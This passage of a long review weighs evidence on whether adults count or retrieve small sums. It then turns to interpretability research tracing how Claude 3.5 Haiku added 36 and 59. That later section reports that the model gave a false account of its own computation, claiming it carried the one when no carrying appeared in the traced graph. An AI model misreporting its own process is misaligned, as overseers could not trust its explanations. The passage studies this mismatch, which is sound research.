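In the last column, times rise until the total reaches 8 and then dip slightly, with no break where automated counting should stop. When the sums are split at 4, times rise steeply in one column and show no steady trend in the other. Seeing a boundary at 4 depends largely on having a reason to look for one.

Chen and Campbell also object to the week between the timed trials and the reports. If students counted during the timed trials but remembered the answers by the time they reported, their slow early trials would be classed as retrieval. The 51 students, who supposedly always remembered the answers, averaged 821 ms on the 12 small sums. That was slower than the 716 ms in the 2013 study and the 729 ms among 100 students in Canada, although neither of those groups had been screened for conscious counting.

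Some contamination of this kind seems likely, but the amount needed to explain the difference depends on how slow the hidden trials were. Chen and Campbell estimate that working out a sum of 7 adds about 250 ms. If so, the students would have had to work out 4 + 3 on about 80% of trials, and 2 + 1 on none, to produce the whole 198 ms difference. If working it out added 870 ms, the gap between counting and retrieval among Geary and Wiley's students, 23% would be enough. Even that is a lot for people who reported no counting on these sums a week later. Contamination probably explains part of the slope, but not all of it.

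It might also explain a result that Uittenhove and colleagues took as support for their theory. They tested the students' working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds. The slope on the small sums was 70 ms for the third of the 51 students with the lowest scores and 29 ms for the third with the highest. If each step is slower for people with less working memory, the delays should add up over the steps, as they did. But conscious counting also uses working memory, and Chen and Campbell point out that retrieval does too.

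### Retrieval that gets slower as the numbers grow

Chen and Campbell's most important argument is that people who retrieve every answer could produce the same response times. In Campbell's 1995 model, seeing 4 + 3 activates the memory of that sum and of similar ones, such as 4 + 4 and 5 + 3. These memories inhibit one another over repeated cycles until one becomes strong enough to give the answer. This takes more cycles when the competing memories are more similar.

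Similarity in the model depends partly on shared numbers and partly on how close the answers are, according to the formula

log[L / (L − S)]

where L is the larger answer and S the smaller. For the neighboring answers 3 and 4 this is log 4, and for 7 and 8 it is log 8, which is one and a half times as large. Bigger answers are harder to tell apart, so retrieving them takes longer.

Campbell's original model left out sums that include a 1. Chen and Campbell added them, ran the model on the 12 small sums, and compared the number of cycles with the 51 students' times. The correlation was .964, with each cycle corresponding to about 28 ms. The model did not reproduce the extra speed on sums with a 1, one of the details Chen and Campbell had cited against the counting theory. But it shows that times can rise almost in a straight line with the sum without any counting.

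### The rejoinder

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, replied on three points.

They began with the boundary. On sums with a 1, they note, times rise up to 4 + 1, drop at 5 + 1 and are irregular after that, which is what one would expect if counting stopped at 4. They object that Chen and Campbell could make the boundary disappear only by setting aside totals of 9 and 10. The special status of 10 also finds little support in these data, because the students were no faster on totals of 10 than on totals of 9. And if 9 benefits from being next to 10, so should 11, but totals of 11 took much longer. (The rejoinder puts the gap at almost 3 seconds, apparently a slip, since the 2016 averages differ by about 0.3 seconds.)

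The comparison with 11 is weaker than the rest because adults often work out sums above 10, which could hide any help from memory. The objection about leaving out awkward totals is fair. Uittenhove and colleagues' categories, which they took from the 2013 theory, also separate 4 + 3 from 5 + 2, although both total 7.

Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that if the interference model were right, competition would keep growing beyond the small sums, so times would keep rising too. But the 51 students' slope on the sums with larger numbers was −5 ms, and still only 1 ms when totals of 10 were left out. Chen and Campbell had anticipated this objection, pointing out that across all 90 students, times on sums reported as retrieved rose by 40 ms per unit across totals from 3 to 17. But Uittenhove and colleagues had already cautioned against that comparison, because the people who report retrieving 9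 + 7 are not the same people who report retrieving 4 + 2.

Chen and Campbell also raised a theoretical objection, that nobody has shown that the digit 4 automatically calls up four items in the mind while the digit 5 does not. Thevenot and Barrouillet answer that they never claimed this. In their account, an adult has to intend to add before the steps run, and only the steps are automatic. Larger numbers are excluded because their items would not fit in the focus of attention. This reply corrects a misreading but gives no evidence that adults represent digits as separate items when they add.

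The rejoinder does not explain the difference between 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, or address the week's delay before the reports. Each side had shown that the other's theory does not account for some of the data.

### Whether children speed up or switch

The theory that adults count small sums automatically also predicts that children will keep counting them and get faster, whereas the retrieval theory predicts that children will switch from counting to memory. In *Ten-year-old children strategies in mental addition*, Thevenot, Barrouillet and colleagues (2016) concluded from the response times of 42 ten-year-olds that they still counted to solve non-tie sums with numbers from 2 to 4. More and less expert children differed only in speed.

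*Developmental changes in size effects for simple tie and non-tie addition problems* (Bagnoud, Dewi and colleagues, 2021) covered a wider range of ages. On non-tie sums up to 10, the slope fell from 298 ms per unit at the start of first grade to 85 ms in fifth grade and 34 ms in adults. On ties, the slope seen in first graders had disappeared by third grade, as expected if children had switched to retrieval. On non-tie sums with numbers from 2 to 4, a slope remained at every age.

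They also found that times did not rise across totals of 8, 9 and 10 at any age, including first grade. This counts against Chen and Campbell's explanation, since six-year-olds have hardly had time to learn the sums to 10 so well that the sums to 9 benefit. The result is also hard to explain with the counting theory, because first graders work out such sums by counting and their times were still flat. Flat times in adults are therefore poor evidence that adults retrieve the answers. Bagnoud and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau has no definite explanation.

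This may be partly because the total is a poor measure of how many counts a sum needs. For non-tie sums without a 1, the smaller number averages 2.5 when the total is 8 and 3 when it is 9 or 10, so a child using the min strategy would need barely more counts as the total rises. The min strategy would also explain why every age group was faster on 5 + 2, which takes two counts, than on 4 + 3, which takes three. Uittenhove and colleagues' full sample of adults was also faster on 5 + 2, and across their non-tie sums up to 10, the smaller number predicted times better than the total did (.80 against .58). Some of those adults reported counting, so the pattern may come from them.

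In *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023) looked for when counting becomes automatic. They gave 98 children addition problems, sometimes showing the plus sign 150 ms before the numbers. The argument is that a plus sign can prepare someone to carry out a procedure, but not to remember a sum they haven't seen yet. On small sums, 13- to 15-year-olds answered 74 ms faster when they saw the sign early, while younger children showed no reliable benefit. Poletti and colleagues concluded that counting becomes automatic at around 13.

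That conclusion depends on 23 teenagers. The youngest children saved almost as much time, 64 ms, but their times varied too widely for the saving to be reliable. The teenagers' saving on small sums was also not reliably greater than the 28 ms they saved on larger ones. Chen and Campbell had already questioned the method because their earlier experiment found that an early sign also sped up adults' answers to ties and multiplications, which both sides generally attribute to retrieval.

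The most recent developmental study supports retrieval. In *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (2026, online October 2025), Andras and Macizo timed 61 first and sixth graders on single-digit sums. As in Bagnoud and colleagues' study, the problem-size effect on ties was present in first grade and gone by sixth. On other sums, it was present in both grades. Andras and Macizo argue that this fits a gradual move from counting to retrieval and contradicts automated counting, which requires one process for sums with numbers up to 4 and another for the remaining sums up to 10.

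A slope in sixth graders doesn't by itself favor either theory, because slow counting, fast counting and retrieval with interference could all produce one. The argument depends on the slope continuing past the boundary. The studies seem to differ on this in their data as well as their interpretations, because Poletti and colleagues' 10- to 12-year-olds, who were about the same age, slowed down across the small sums but not across the larger ones. If counting becomes automatic only at 13, twelve-year-olds may also be too young to show what adults do.

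Training adults on an unfamiliar sequence avoids comparing different age groups. In *A computational model of counting along a mental line*, Chouteau, Mazens and colleagues (2021) had 19 students memorize an arbitrary series of letters beginning X, G, R, Q. For 15 sessions, the students judged whether statements such as X + 3 = Q were true. Each extra step added 760 ms to their response times at first and 82 ms by the end. Chouteau and colleagues take the remaining 82 ms as a sign that the students were still counting, but much faster. Occasional slow counting could also explain it, since students who still took 760 ms per step on 11% of trials and remembered the answers on the rest would show about the same average increase per step.

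### Two theories and one response time

Suppose an adult answers 4 + 3 in 908 ms and says "I remembered". If the adult counted automatically, the seven steps took 329 ms and the report is wrong. If the adult retrieved the answer from memory while similar sums competed with it, that competition could have added the same 329 ms, and the report is right. Timing the adult on a thousand more sums would measure the 908 ms more precisely without making either explanation more likely.

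Response times can test a report only when the possible strategies predict different times, as they did for Geary and Wiley's counting trials and Siegler and Stern's unreported shortcuts. For adults who report remembering 3 + 2, remembering and fast counting predict the same times. The 47 ms slope is a reason to doubt these reports, but it can't show that they are wrong.

The theories do make different predictions about practice. Practising 4 + 3 should speed up 3 + 2 if adults count to solve both, because they get faster at the shared procedure, but not if they retrieve both answers from memory. Chen and Campbell describe experiments in which practising some sums did not speed up others, even among sums with a 1, which would seem the easiest to count. Practice did carry over between sums with a 0, which people solve by a rule, and between problems in which people count through the alphabet,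 such as B + 5 = G.

Chen and Campbell report that adults got faster on sums with a 1 when those sums were repeated, which counts against the idea that adults have practised small sums so much that they have no speed left to gain. Thevenot and colleagues had earlier used a footnote to dismiss the lack of transfer from practised sums to unpractised ones. They argued that people are known to solve sums with a 1 by a rule, so practice should have carried over there too, and the lack of transfer casts doubt on the test. Chen and Campbell answered that whether adults use a rule for those sums is the point in dispute.

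## Checks from memory tests, time distributions and brain recordings

Psychologists could not tell from average response times whether adults count or recall the answer when they add small numbers, and the adults' own reports were also disputed. Some have therefore looked for other possible signs of working out an answer, such as a weaker memory for the numbers in the problem, a longer tail of slow answers, or a different pattern of brain activity.

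### Recognizing the numbers afterwards

To add 37 and 28, a person might split them into 30 + 7 and 20 + 8, add the tens to get 50, add 7 and 8 to get 15, and then add 50 and 15. While they do this, their memory of 37 and 28 begins to fade. Someone who remembers that 6 + 3 is 9 doesn't have to break up either number. In *Retrieval or nonretrieval strategies in mental arithmetic?* (2007), Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol used this difference to detect procedures without asking people to report how they solved the problem.

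The 57 students at a French university saw one number, pressed a key to replace it with a second, and pressed again to see a third. They judged whether the third number was the sum of the first two on addition trials, and whether it lay between them on comparison trials. On one third of all trials, a fourth number followed, and the students had to say whether it was one of the first two. After 9, 4 and 13, for instance, the correct response to 5 is no. The other trials had no fourth number, so the students had little reason to memorize the numbers deliberately.

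Comparing numbers leaves them whole. If students recognize a number more slowly after adding than after comparing, they have probably worked out the sum.

| Numbers | Example | Recognition time after adding | After comparing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 and 3 | 1,180 ms | 1,127 ms | 53 ms (not reliable) |
| Medium | 9 and 4 | 1,358 ms | 1,157 ms | 201 ms |
| Large | 28 and 13 | 1,562 ms | 1,185 ms | 377 ms |

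Thevenot and colleagues concluded that students retrieved the small sums and worked out at least some of the others. This agrees with the reports LeFevre and colleagues collected, in which adults said they used procedures mostly on sums above 10. A second experiment compared 17 students who scored high on an arithmetic test with 17 who scored low. On medium sums, adding slowed the low scorers' recognition by 195 ms but did not slow the high scorers', which suggested that skilled adults retrieve these sums.

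Because only seventeen people were tested, finding no difference is not strong evidence of retrieval. Also, a skilled adult who quickly turns 9 + 4 into 10 + 3 might still recognize the 9 and the 4 easily. The same doubt applies to the small sums, and Thevenot later helped develop the theory that adults solve them by counting automatically.

Students may also have forgotten the numbers because adding took longer than comparing. Thevenot and colleagues replied that the second number had been off the screen for less time after an addition (1,149 ms) than after a comparison (1,402 ms), because students did the sum while still looking at the number. But they also looked at it for longer when adding, so the delay from when it first appeared was longer for additions (2,832 ms) than for comparisons (2,555 ms). This longer delay could matter if, as the test assumes, people stop attending to the original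 numbers while they calculate.

### Memory or difficulty

Metcalfe and Jamie Campbell raised a different objection, that people are slow to start any new task after a hard one. Adding 28 and 13 is harder than comparing them with a third number, so it might slow the next response even if the memory of both numbers were intact.

They repeated the experiment with 24 Canadian students, but on some trials the students judged whether the last number was odd or even, which requires no memory of the earlier numbers. Compared with large comparisons, large additions slowed recognition by 390 ms and the odd-or-even judgment by 162 ms. If switching adds the same delay in both tasks, it accounts for about 40% of the effect on recognition (162 ÷ 390), leaving about 60% that could reflect damaged memory.

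Recognition slowed by 631 ms for the second number but by only 140 ms for the first. This difference favored the memory explanation, since one would expect it if people solve 28 + 13 by keeping the 28 and splitting the 13. Metcalfe later suggested that switching tasks might itself disrupt memory for the more recent number.

The Canadian students showed no effect on medium sums, which matter most here because adults' reports of retrieval and procedures are most mixed on them. Metcalfe and Campbell point out that these students found medium sums only a little harder than small ones, so there was less difficulty to carry over. The students may also have retrieved more of the medium sums.

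The developers of the test replied in *Identifying strategies in arithmetic with the operand recognition paradigm* (2015). In three experiments, they inserted another task between the problem and the recognition question, so that people always switched to recognition from a similar task. Recognition was still slower after adding than after comparing, and they concluded that strategies cause most of the effect. Metcalfe and Campbell's own estimate of 60% is consistent with that conclusion.

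### Comparing the memory test with reports

Even if the test measures memory, it may be too insensitive to replace reports. Metcalfe and Campbell gave people single-digit additions and multiplications, tested recognition after half of them, and asked for a strategy report after every one. In one experiment, 24 people reported using procedures on 24% of additions and 8% of multiplications. Recognition should therefore have been slower after addition, but it took 1,032 ms after addition and 1,039 ms after multiplication. An earlier experiment with 48 people had a similar result. Metcalfe concluded that the test is not a reliable substitute for reports.

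Another result from the same data is more encouraging for reports. Metcalfe and Campbell compared small additions that people said they had worked out with large multiplications that they said they had remembered. The two took about equally long to solve (1,519 and 1,607 ms), but among the 15 people who had trials of both kinds, recognition took 1,286 ms after the additions and 1,102 ms after the multiplications. The reports therefore predicted a difference in recognition time that the response times did not. People could still have inferred their strategy from effort, since a second and a half is slow for a small addition but ordinary for a large multiplication. Someone whose attention had wandered during a small addition might also have answered slowly, said "I worked it out", and then recognized the number slowly too.

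This comparison also shows why the overall test might have found nothing. If a procedure slows recognition by 184 ms, and people use procedures on 16 percentage points more additions than multiplications, the average difference should be only about 29 ms (0.16 × 184). The multiplications were harder, which would have slowed their recognition and reduced this difference. Metcalfe and Campbell also analysed each person's median time, which a minority of slow trials hardly changes. The experiment with 48 people compared separate groups, with a margin of error of roughly ±140 ms, so it could not have detected a 29 ms difference.

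Reports and the memory test conflicted more directly on subtraction. *Mental subtraction in high- and lower skilled arithmetic problem solvers* (Thevenot, Castel and colleagues, 2010) used both methods. On medium problems such as 11 − 7, subtracting slowed recognition for less skilled adults but not for skilled ones, suggesting that only the skilled adults had retrieved the answers. Yet both groups reported about the same mixture of retrieval and procedures. Thevenot and her coauthors took this to mean that the memory test had detected a difference that the reports did not show.

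But the reports may have been right. Núñez-Peña, Colomé and Tubau note in *Efficiency of Arithmetic Procedures Modulates the Problem-Size Effect in Subtraction* that the less skilled adults reported more counting and splitting of numbers, while the skilled adults reported more efficient procedures. Solving 11 − 7 by counting down seven steps gives a person more numbers to confuse with the original two than using 7 + 4 = 11. In their own experiment, skilled and less skilled adults again reported similar strategies. The two groups were equally fast when they reported retrieval, but the skilled adults did better when they reported procedures. This supports the explanation, but only if the reports are accurate.

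### Slower overall, or a longer tail

An average can rise because every answer takes slightly longer or because a few answers take much longer. To separate these, researchers can fit a curve called the ex-Gaussian to a person's response times. It treats each time as the sum of two random parts. One part follows the familiar bell curve, with mean μ (mu). The other is usually short but occasionally very long, with mean τ (tau). The average time is then

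mean RT = μ + τ

A general slowing raises μ, and a longer tail of slow answers raises τ. In the invented data below, a person at first retrieves every answer, taking 800 ms on average. μ and τ are fitted to the mean, spread and skewness of each set of times.

| What happens | Mean | μ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers retrieved | 800 ms | 700 ms | 100 ms |
| Every retrieval takes 100 ms longer | 900 ms | 800 ms | 100 ms |
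| A fifth of trials take 500 ms longer | 900 ms | 709 ms | 191 ms |
| Half the trials take 500 ms longer | 1,050 ms | 950 ms | 100 ms |

The second and third rows have the same mean, but the extra time is in μ in one and almost entirely in τ in the other. If the person used a procedure on the slow fifth of trials, τ reflects this. It does not work in the last row, where half the trials are slow, because they no longer form a tail and the whole increase appears in μ.

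Penner-Wilger, Leth-Steensen and colleagues (2002), in *Decomposing the Mean*, fitted such curves to response times for small and large multiplication problems. In 2006 Campbell and Penner-Wilger added strategy reports to see how μ and τ changed when they excluded trials on which students reported using a procedure. They analysed data from 47 students, who each solved 576 single-digit additions, half written in digits and half in words. The students reported retrieval on 71% of trials, and their procedure trials were 410 ms slower on average.

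Leaving out the procedure trials lowered τ from 348 to 231 ms but hardly changed μ. It also reduced the problem-size effect from 176 to 61 ms in τ, but only from 120 to 98 ms in μ. Metcalfe concludes that procedures affected average times mainly through τ. For large sums written in words, however, where students reported procedures on half the trials, procedures raised μ as well, much as in the last row of the invented data.

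Campbell and Penner-Wilger took the link between reported procedures and τ as support for the reports being accurate. But, as with LeFevre and colleagues' results, the link would also appear if people retrieved every answer and reported a procedure whenever they had been slow. People whose response times had longer tails would then report more procedures, as the students did (a correlation of .42).

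The method might be more useful where there are no reports to sort the trials by. Metcalfe and Campbell timed 74 people on problems that they either heard or saw in digits. Hearing the problems made the problem-size effect larger for addition and smaller for multiplication, and both changes were in τ rather than μ. They suggested that hearing a problem changes which strategy people choose. That is plausible, but anything else that occasionally delays an answer, such as a lapse of attention or a failed first attempt to remember, would also raise τ.

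### What EEG and fMRI add

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In arithmetic studies, researchers usually measure how strong a rhythm is while a person solves a problem (A) compared with a moment of rest just before it (B):

change = (A − B) / B × 100%

If a rhythm's strength goes from 10 units to 12, the change is +20%. The theta rhythm, at about 3 to 6 cycles a second, tends to strengthen when people retrieve information from memory. The alpha rhythm, at about 8 to 13 cycles a second, tends to weaken when a task takes more effort.

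Grabner and De Smedt (2011) recorded EEG while people solved small and large additions and subtractions and reported their strategy after each one. According to *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, problems reported as retrieved showed stronger theta activity on the left side of the head, and problems reported as worked out showed weaker alpha activity on both sides. Sorting the trials by problem size produced much the same pattern. The EEG differences alone are therefore weak evidence that the reports were accurate, because people could have said "retrieved" for every small problem and "worked out" for every large one.

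Grabner and De Smedt therefore looked at the large problems separately. On these, theta was stronger when people said they had retrieved the answer than when they said they had worked it out. Among problems reported as retrieved, size made no difference to theta. The reports evidently contained information about individual problems that problem size did not.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, has produced a similar result. In *How are things adding up*, differences in brain activity between arithmetic operations disappeared once the researchers accounted for each person's strategy ratings, but differences between retrieval and procedures remained.

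Problems of the same size can still differ in response time. People probably answered large problems faster when they reported retrieving the answer than when they reported working it out. If they based their reports on how quick or easy a problem had felt, the two groups of trials would still differ in effort, and so probably in EEG. A stricter test would compare retrieval and procedure reports on problems of the same size that took the same time. The results are also averages over many trials, so their close agreement does not mean that EEG could confirm the report on any one trial.

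### Trials on which the measures disagree

Tenison, Fincham and Anderson (2014) combined strategy reports, response times and fMRI. How much these measures together reveal about a single trial depends on how accurate each one is and whether their errors tend to occur on the same trials.

Suppose people retrieve half the answers from memory, and verbal reports identify the strategy correctly 90% of the time, response times 75% and brain activity 70%, with independent errors. When all three measures indicate retrieval, the odds of retrieval are 9 × 3 × 2.33 = 63 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. When someone reports remembering the answer but the other two measures indicate a procedure, the odds fall to 9 ÷ 3 ÷ 2.33, or about 1.3 to 1. That is a probability of 56%, only slightly better than chance.

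In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A slow, effortful retrieval may look like a procedure both in the response time and in the scanner. If brain activity added nothing to what the response time showed, the odds that the report on the disputed trial was right would be 3 to 1, or 75%. Researchers would also have to avoid training a computer on the reports to recognize retrieval from brain activity, because it would learn any mistakes in the reports.

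In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, Brunner, Koren and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG from 31 children as they solved 40 subtractions and 40 multiplications. After each problem, the children reported whether they had retrieved the answer, used a procedure or didn't know. The researchers had explained the two strategies with examples and told the children that neither was better. They kept only the small problems that children said they had retrieved and the large ones they said they had worked out, which excluded problems where the reported strategy didn't match the one expected from the problem's size. As in adults, the retrieved problems showed stronger theta on the left and a smaller decrease in alpha.

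Discarding the other trials makes sense for finding out what retrieval and procedures look like in children's EEG, because the remaining trials are the most likely to be labelled correctly. But the study then can't test the reports, because the retained groups differ in problem size as well as reported strategy, and either could account for the EEG difference. A child who based every report on the size of the numbers, saying "retrieved" for 6 − 2 and "procedure" for 16 × 6, would have had every trial retained, even though those reports would not show how the child solved the problems.

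One comparison within the retained trials bears on the accuracy of the children's reports. Theta was stronger for multiplications they reported retrieving than for subtractions they reported retrieving, although they were equally fast and accurate on both. Brunner and colleagues suggest that remembering a product may differ from remembering the answer to a subtraction, or that children this age retrieve multiplications more often. If the second explanation is right, the children must have worked out some of the subtractions they said they had remembered, and response times did not reveal this.

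The discarded trials could provide a better test. If children are right when they say they remembered the answer to a large problem, their theta should be stronger than on large problems they say they worked out, as Grabner and De Smedt found. Theta should also be weaker on small problems they say they worked out than on small problems they say they retrieved. Both comparisons would need matched response times and enough discarded trials from each child to distinguish a correct report from a guess based on effort.

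## How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and what it said it did

Response times, memory tests and brain recordings give indirect evidence of how a person solved a sum. With a language model, researchers can record every number in the computation, although there are billions of them and none is labeled. In March 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this access to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company had released in October 2024, added 36 and 59. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, but they found no carrying in the part of the computation they had traced.

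### Features and attribution graphs

A language model breaks text into tokens, such as words, parts of words or short numbers, and passes each token through a fixed series of layers. Much of the computation happens in units called neurons. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little from seeing that one is active. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's neurons, with 30 million units called features. On average, only about 235 features are active at a given token, and many respond to something a person can name, such as numbers that end in 9.

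An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others as the model produced one particular token. The influence of one feature on another is

influence = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

A feature becomes active if its inputs add up to more than its threshold. Suppose features for "first number ends in 6" and "second number ends in 9" both connect to the same later feature. The first has an activity of 2 and a connection weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.8. The second has an activity of 3 and a connection weight of 0.3, so it contributes 0.9. If the later feature has a threshold of 1.5, neither contribution is enough alone, but their sum of 1.7 is, so the feature responds only to a 6 and a 9 together.

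A full graph can contain millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. This pruning typically removes about 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation. They then group similar features by hand and label each group.

### Maps of 10,000 sums

The researchers could check their feature labels unusually well in arithmetic. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, recorded each feature's activity at the equals sign, and plotted it on a square with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature for second numbers near 57 makes a band parallel to one side. A feature for totals near 92 makes a diagonal band, because sums with the same total, such as 40 + 52, 41 + 51 and 42 + 50, lie on one diagonal. A feature for last digits of 6 and 9 makes a grid of isolated points, such as 36 + 59 and 46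 + 19, with 200 points if it responds to both orders.

The researchers used the maps to correct some mistakes. Judging from ordinary text alone, they had thought a 6-and-9 feature detected any total ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. The two are easy to tell apart on the maps, since a feature for totals ending in 5 would also respond to 32 + 13 and would cover 1,000 of the 10,000 sums.

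### Two pathways to 95

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes two main pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One works with approximate sizes. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for totals near 92. The other pathway uses only the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates features for totals ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95.

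In the simplest picture of the last step, the model picks the number with the right last digit that is closest to its estimate. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, it picks 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. The estimate can therefore be off by up to 4 without changing the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues compare the 6-and-9 feature to an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs such a step and cannot detect the total directly. A feature adds up separate influences from the two numbers, so its input f must satisfy

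f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

because the same four numbers appear on both sides. If the feature responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose totals are not 5. The model avoids this error by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same total or the same last digit.

The graph describes the substitute network, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graph against Haiku itself. They reversed the activity of one group of features at a time, for example from 2 to −2, and measured what changed. Reversing the last-digit feature for either number suppressed the whole last-digit pathway but left most of the rough-size pathway intact. Reversing the rough-size features had the opposite effect.

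The 6-and-9 feature is also active in texts that contain no written-out sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36, because 1959 was the year before the journal's founding. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6-and-9 features with features for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes that began at minute 6 would end at minute 45. Haiku evidently uses this step for addition in general, and altering the step has a predictable effect on the answer.

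### The report compared with the graph

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, received 95, and then asked it to explain briefly how it got that answer. They also traced how Haiku produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as when it was given the sum alone, so the report and the computation they compared it with came from the same conversation.

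| Model's report | Attribution graph | Match |
|---|---|---|
| "I added the ones (6+9=15)" | A 6-and-9 feature activates features for totals ending in 5 | Partial |
| "carried the 1" | Nothing | None |
| "then added the tens (3+5+1=9)" | Features for the rough sizes of both numbers activate one for totals near 92 | None |
| "resulting in 95" | The two pathways combine to give 95 | Correct answer |

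The first clause of the model's explanation, about adding the ones, is only partly right. The graph shows a total ending in 5 rather than a total of 15, so it lacks the 1 that a person would carry. The explanation also uses "then" to put the steps in sequence, although the pathways run in parallel, and it omits the estimate.

The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to only 8, so something must account for the carry. In the graph, the rough-size pathway does this by handling 36 and 59 as whole numbers, which already puts its estimate in the nineties. A person who rounded 59 to 60, thought "96, so 95", and then claimed to have carried the one would be making a similar mistake to Haiku's.

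According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model learns to explain arithmetic and to do arithmetic by different processes. It learns to explain by imitating its training text, where people often describe the school method. Training also strengthens whatever connections help it predict the right number, and this teaches it to calculate using internal steps that no text demonstrates. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers the same explanation more tentatively.

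This is plausible, but the 36 + 59 case doesn't test it. One could test it by training a model on explanations that use a different method, such as rounding 59 to 60 and subtracting 1. If the model's reports changed while its attribution graphs stayed the same, that would be good evidence that it learns to add and to explain addition separately.

The explanation is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people often explain their behavior with theories that any outsider could apply. Anyone who had learned column addition could have written Haiku's report without seeing the graph. Siegler and Stern's second graders also said they had calculated when they had used a shortcut, but they had calculated on earlier problems. Haiku may never have used column addition to produce an answer in a single step.

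### Why intervention takes the place of response time

Response times can't show whether Haiku's report is accurate. The model passes every token through the same layers, so a one-token answer takes about the same time whether the sum is easy or hard. A model can take longer by writing out steps before it answers, but whether those are the steps it actually used is a separate question.

Interventions can replace response times because both test what else should be true if the report is right. If Haiku adds the ones and carries, changing the ones should sometimes change the tens. Researchers cannot make such a precise change in a person. The nearest equivalent is a second task that makes silent counting difficult, but this disrupts far more than one step of one sum.

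Interventions also produce informative errors, which are rare in people. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the feature for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if both last digits had been 9. When they reversed the feature for the final 9, it answered 91, although by the same logic two final 6s should have given 92. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

These answers are weaker evidence against carrying than they may seem. The table compares them with the answers expected from two simple methods and adds an invented case.

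| Last digits after the change | Column addition with a carry | Number closest to an estimate of 92 | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 98 | 88 | 98 |
| 6 and 6 | 92 | 92 | 91 |
| 1 and 2 (invented) | 83 | 93 | – |

Carrying predicts the observed 98, while the simple version of the estimate predicts 88. Ameisen and colleagues say that other signals about size kept the 9 in the tens place. That could be true, since the graph also has a pathway of intermediate precision and "near 92" is a rough label. But the result is not evidence against carrying. Neither is the change from 1995 to 1998, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a one. A better test would use digits such as 1 and 2, which don't produce a carry.

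The stronger evidence against column addition is that suppressing the last-digit pathway inside the model left the feature for totals near 92 mostly unchanged. In column addition, the tens digit depends on whether the ones produce a carry, so disrupting the ones should also have disrupted the tens.

### One sum, one question and a partial graph

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successes. This selection matters little for the claim that Haiku uses a 6-and-9 feature, which the interventions support, but it matters more for the claim that Haiku does not carry, because the graph leaves out parts of the computation where a carry could occur. The substitute network reproduces the neurons' output with an error of about 22%, the method doesn't show how the model selects which earlier tokens to draw information from,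 and pruning removes more of the graph.

A carry feature, on the other hand, should be easy to recognize. It would respond whenever the last digits total 10 or more, which happens in 45% of the 10,000 sums, and its map would show the same staircase in every ten-by-ten block. The network could also detect a carry in one step, unlike a total of 5, because a larger digit always makes a carry more likely. The published graph for 36 + 59 has no such feature. But the maps might not reveal the carry if Haiku spreads it thinly over many features.

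In the human studies, Siegler had weak evidence about each of many trials, with reports that varied, while Lindsey and colleagues had detailed evidence about one trial and one report. If Haiku reports carrying whenever a sum needs it, regardless of how it reached the answer, its reports contain no information about its strategy. If it sometimes reports estimating, researchers could check whether the graphs for those sums differ from the others. They can't tell which is the case from a single example.

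The question may have prompted Haiku to justify its answer. A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get that?" often wants working that proves the answer, so a pupil who just knew it may go through the column method. Such exchanges are presumably common in the model's training data. The students in Uittenhove and colleagues' study had instructions that described retrieval, but the question to Haiku did not indicate that "I estimated" or "I don't know" would be acceptable.

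Even so, Haiku wrote in the past tense that it had carried the one, which appears to be a false description of what happened. Giving Haiku a list of possible strategies might have produced a better report, but it might also have led it to choose whichever one seemed expected, much as Kirk and Ashcraft's instructions influenced adults.

Anthropic says Claude seems "unaware" of its mental arithmetic strategies. That claim goes further than the single example supports, since the example shows only that the model gave a wrong account when asked one open question. The model may have been unable to give a better account, or it may have answered a different question than the researchers intended.

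Other researchers can now repeat the comparison on models whose weights are public. Two months after the two papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs for these models. Collecting many examples would still be slow, since Anthropic said in March that understanding the graph for even a short prompt took a few hours.

### Heuristics instead of a procedure

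Attribution graphs are one way to study how models add, and other methods have produced somewhat different accounts. Most of this research is on smaller public models, so it applies to Haiku only by analogy.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favor some answers over others. They studied individual neurons in four models. In Llama 3 8B, a public model from Meta, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68, it slightly raises the probability of 158, and neurons that respond to other patterns in the problem do the same, so no single neuron has to identify the answer.

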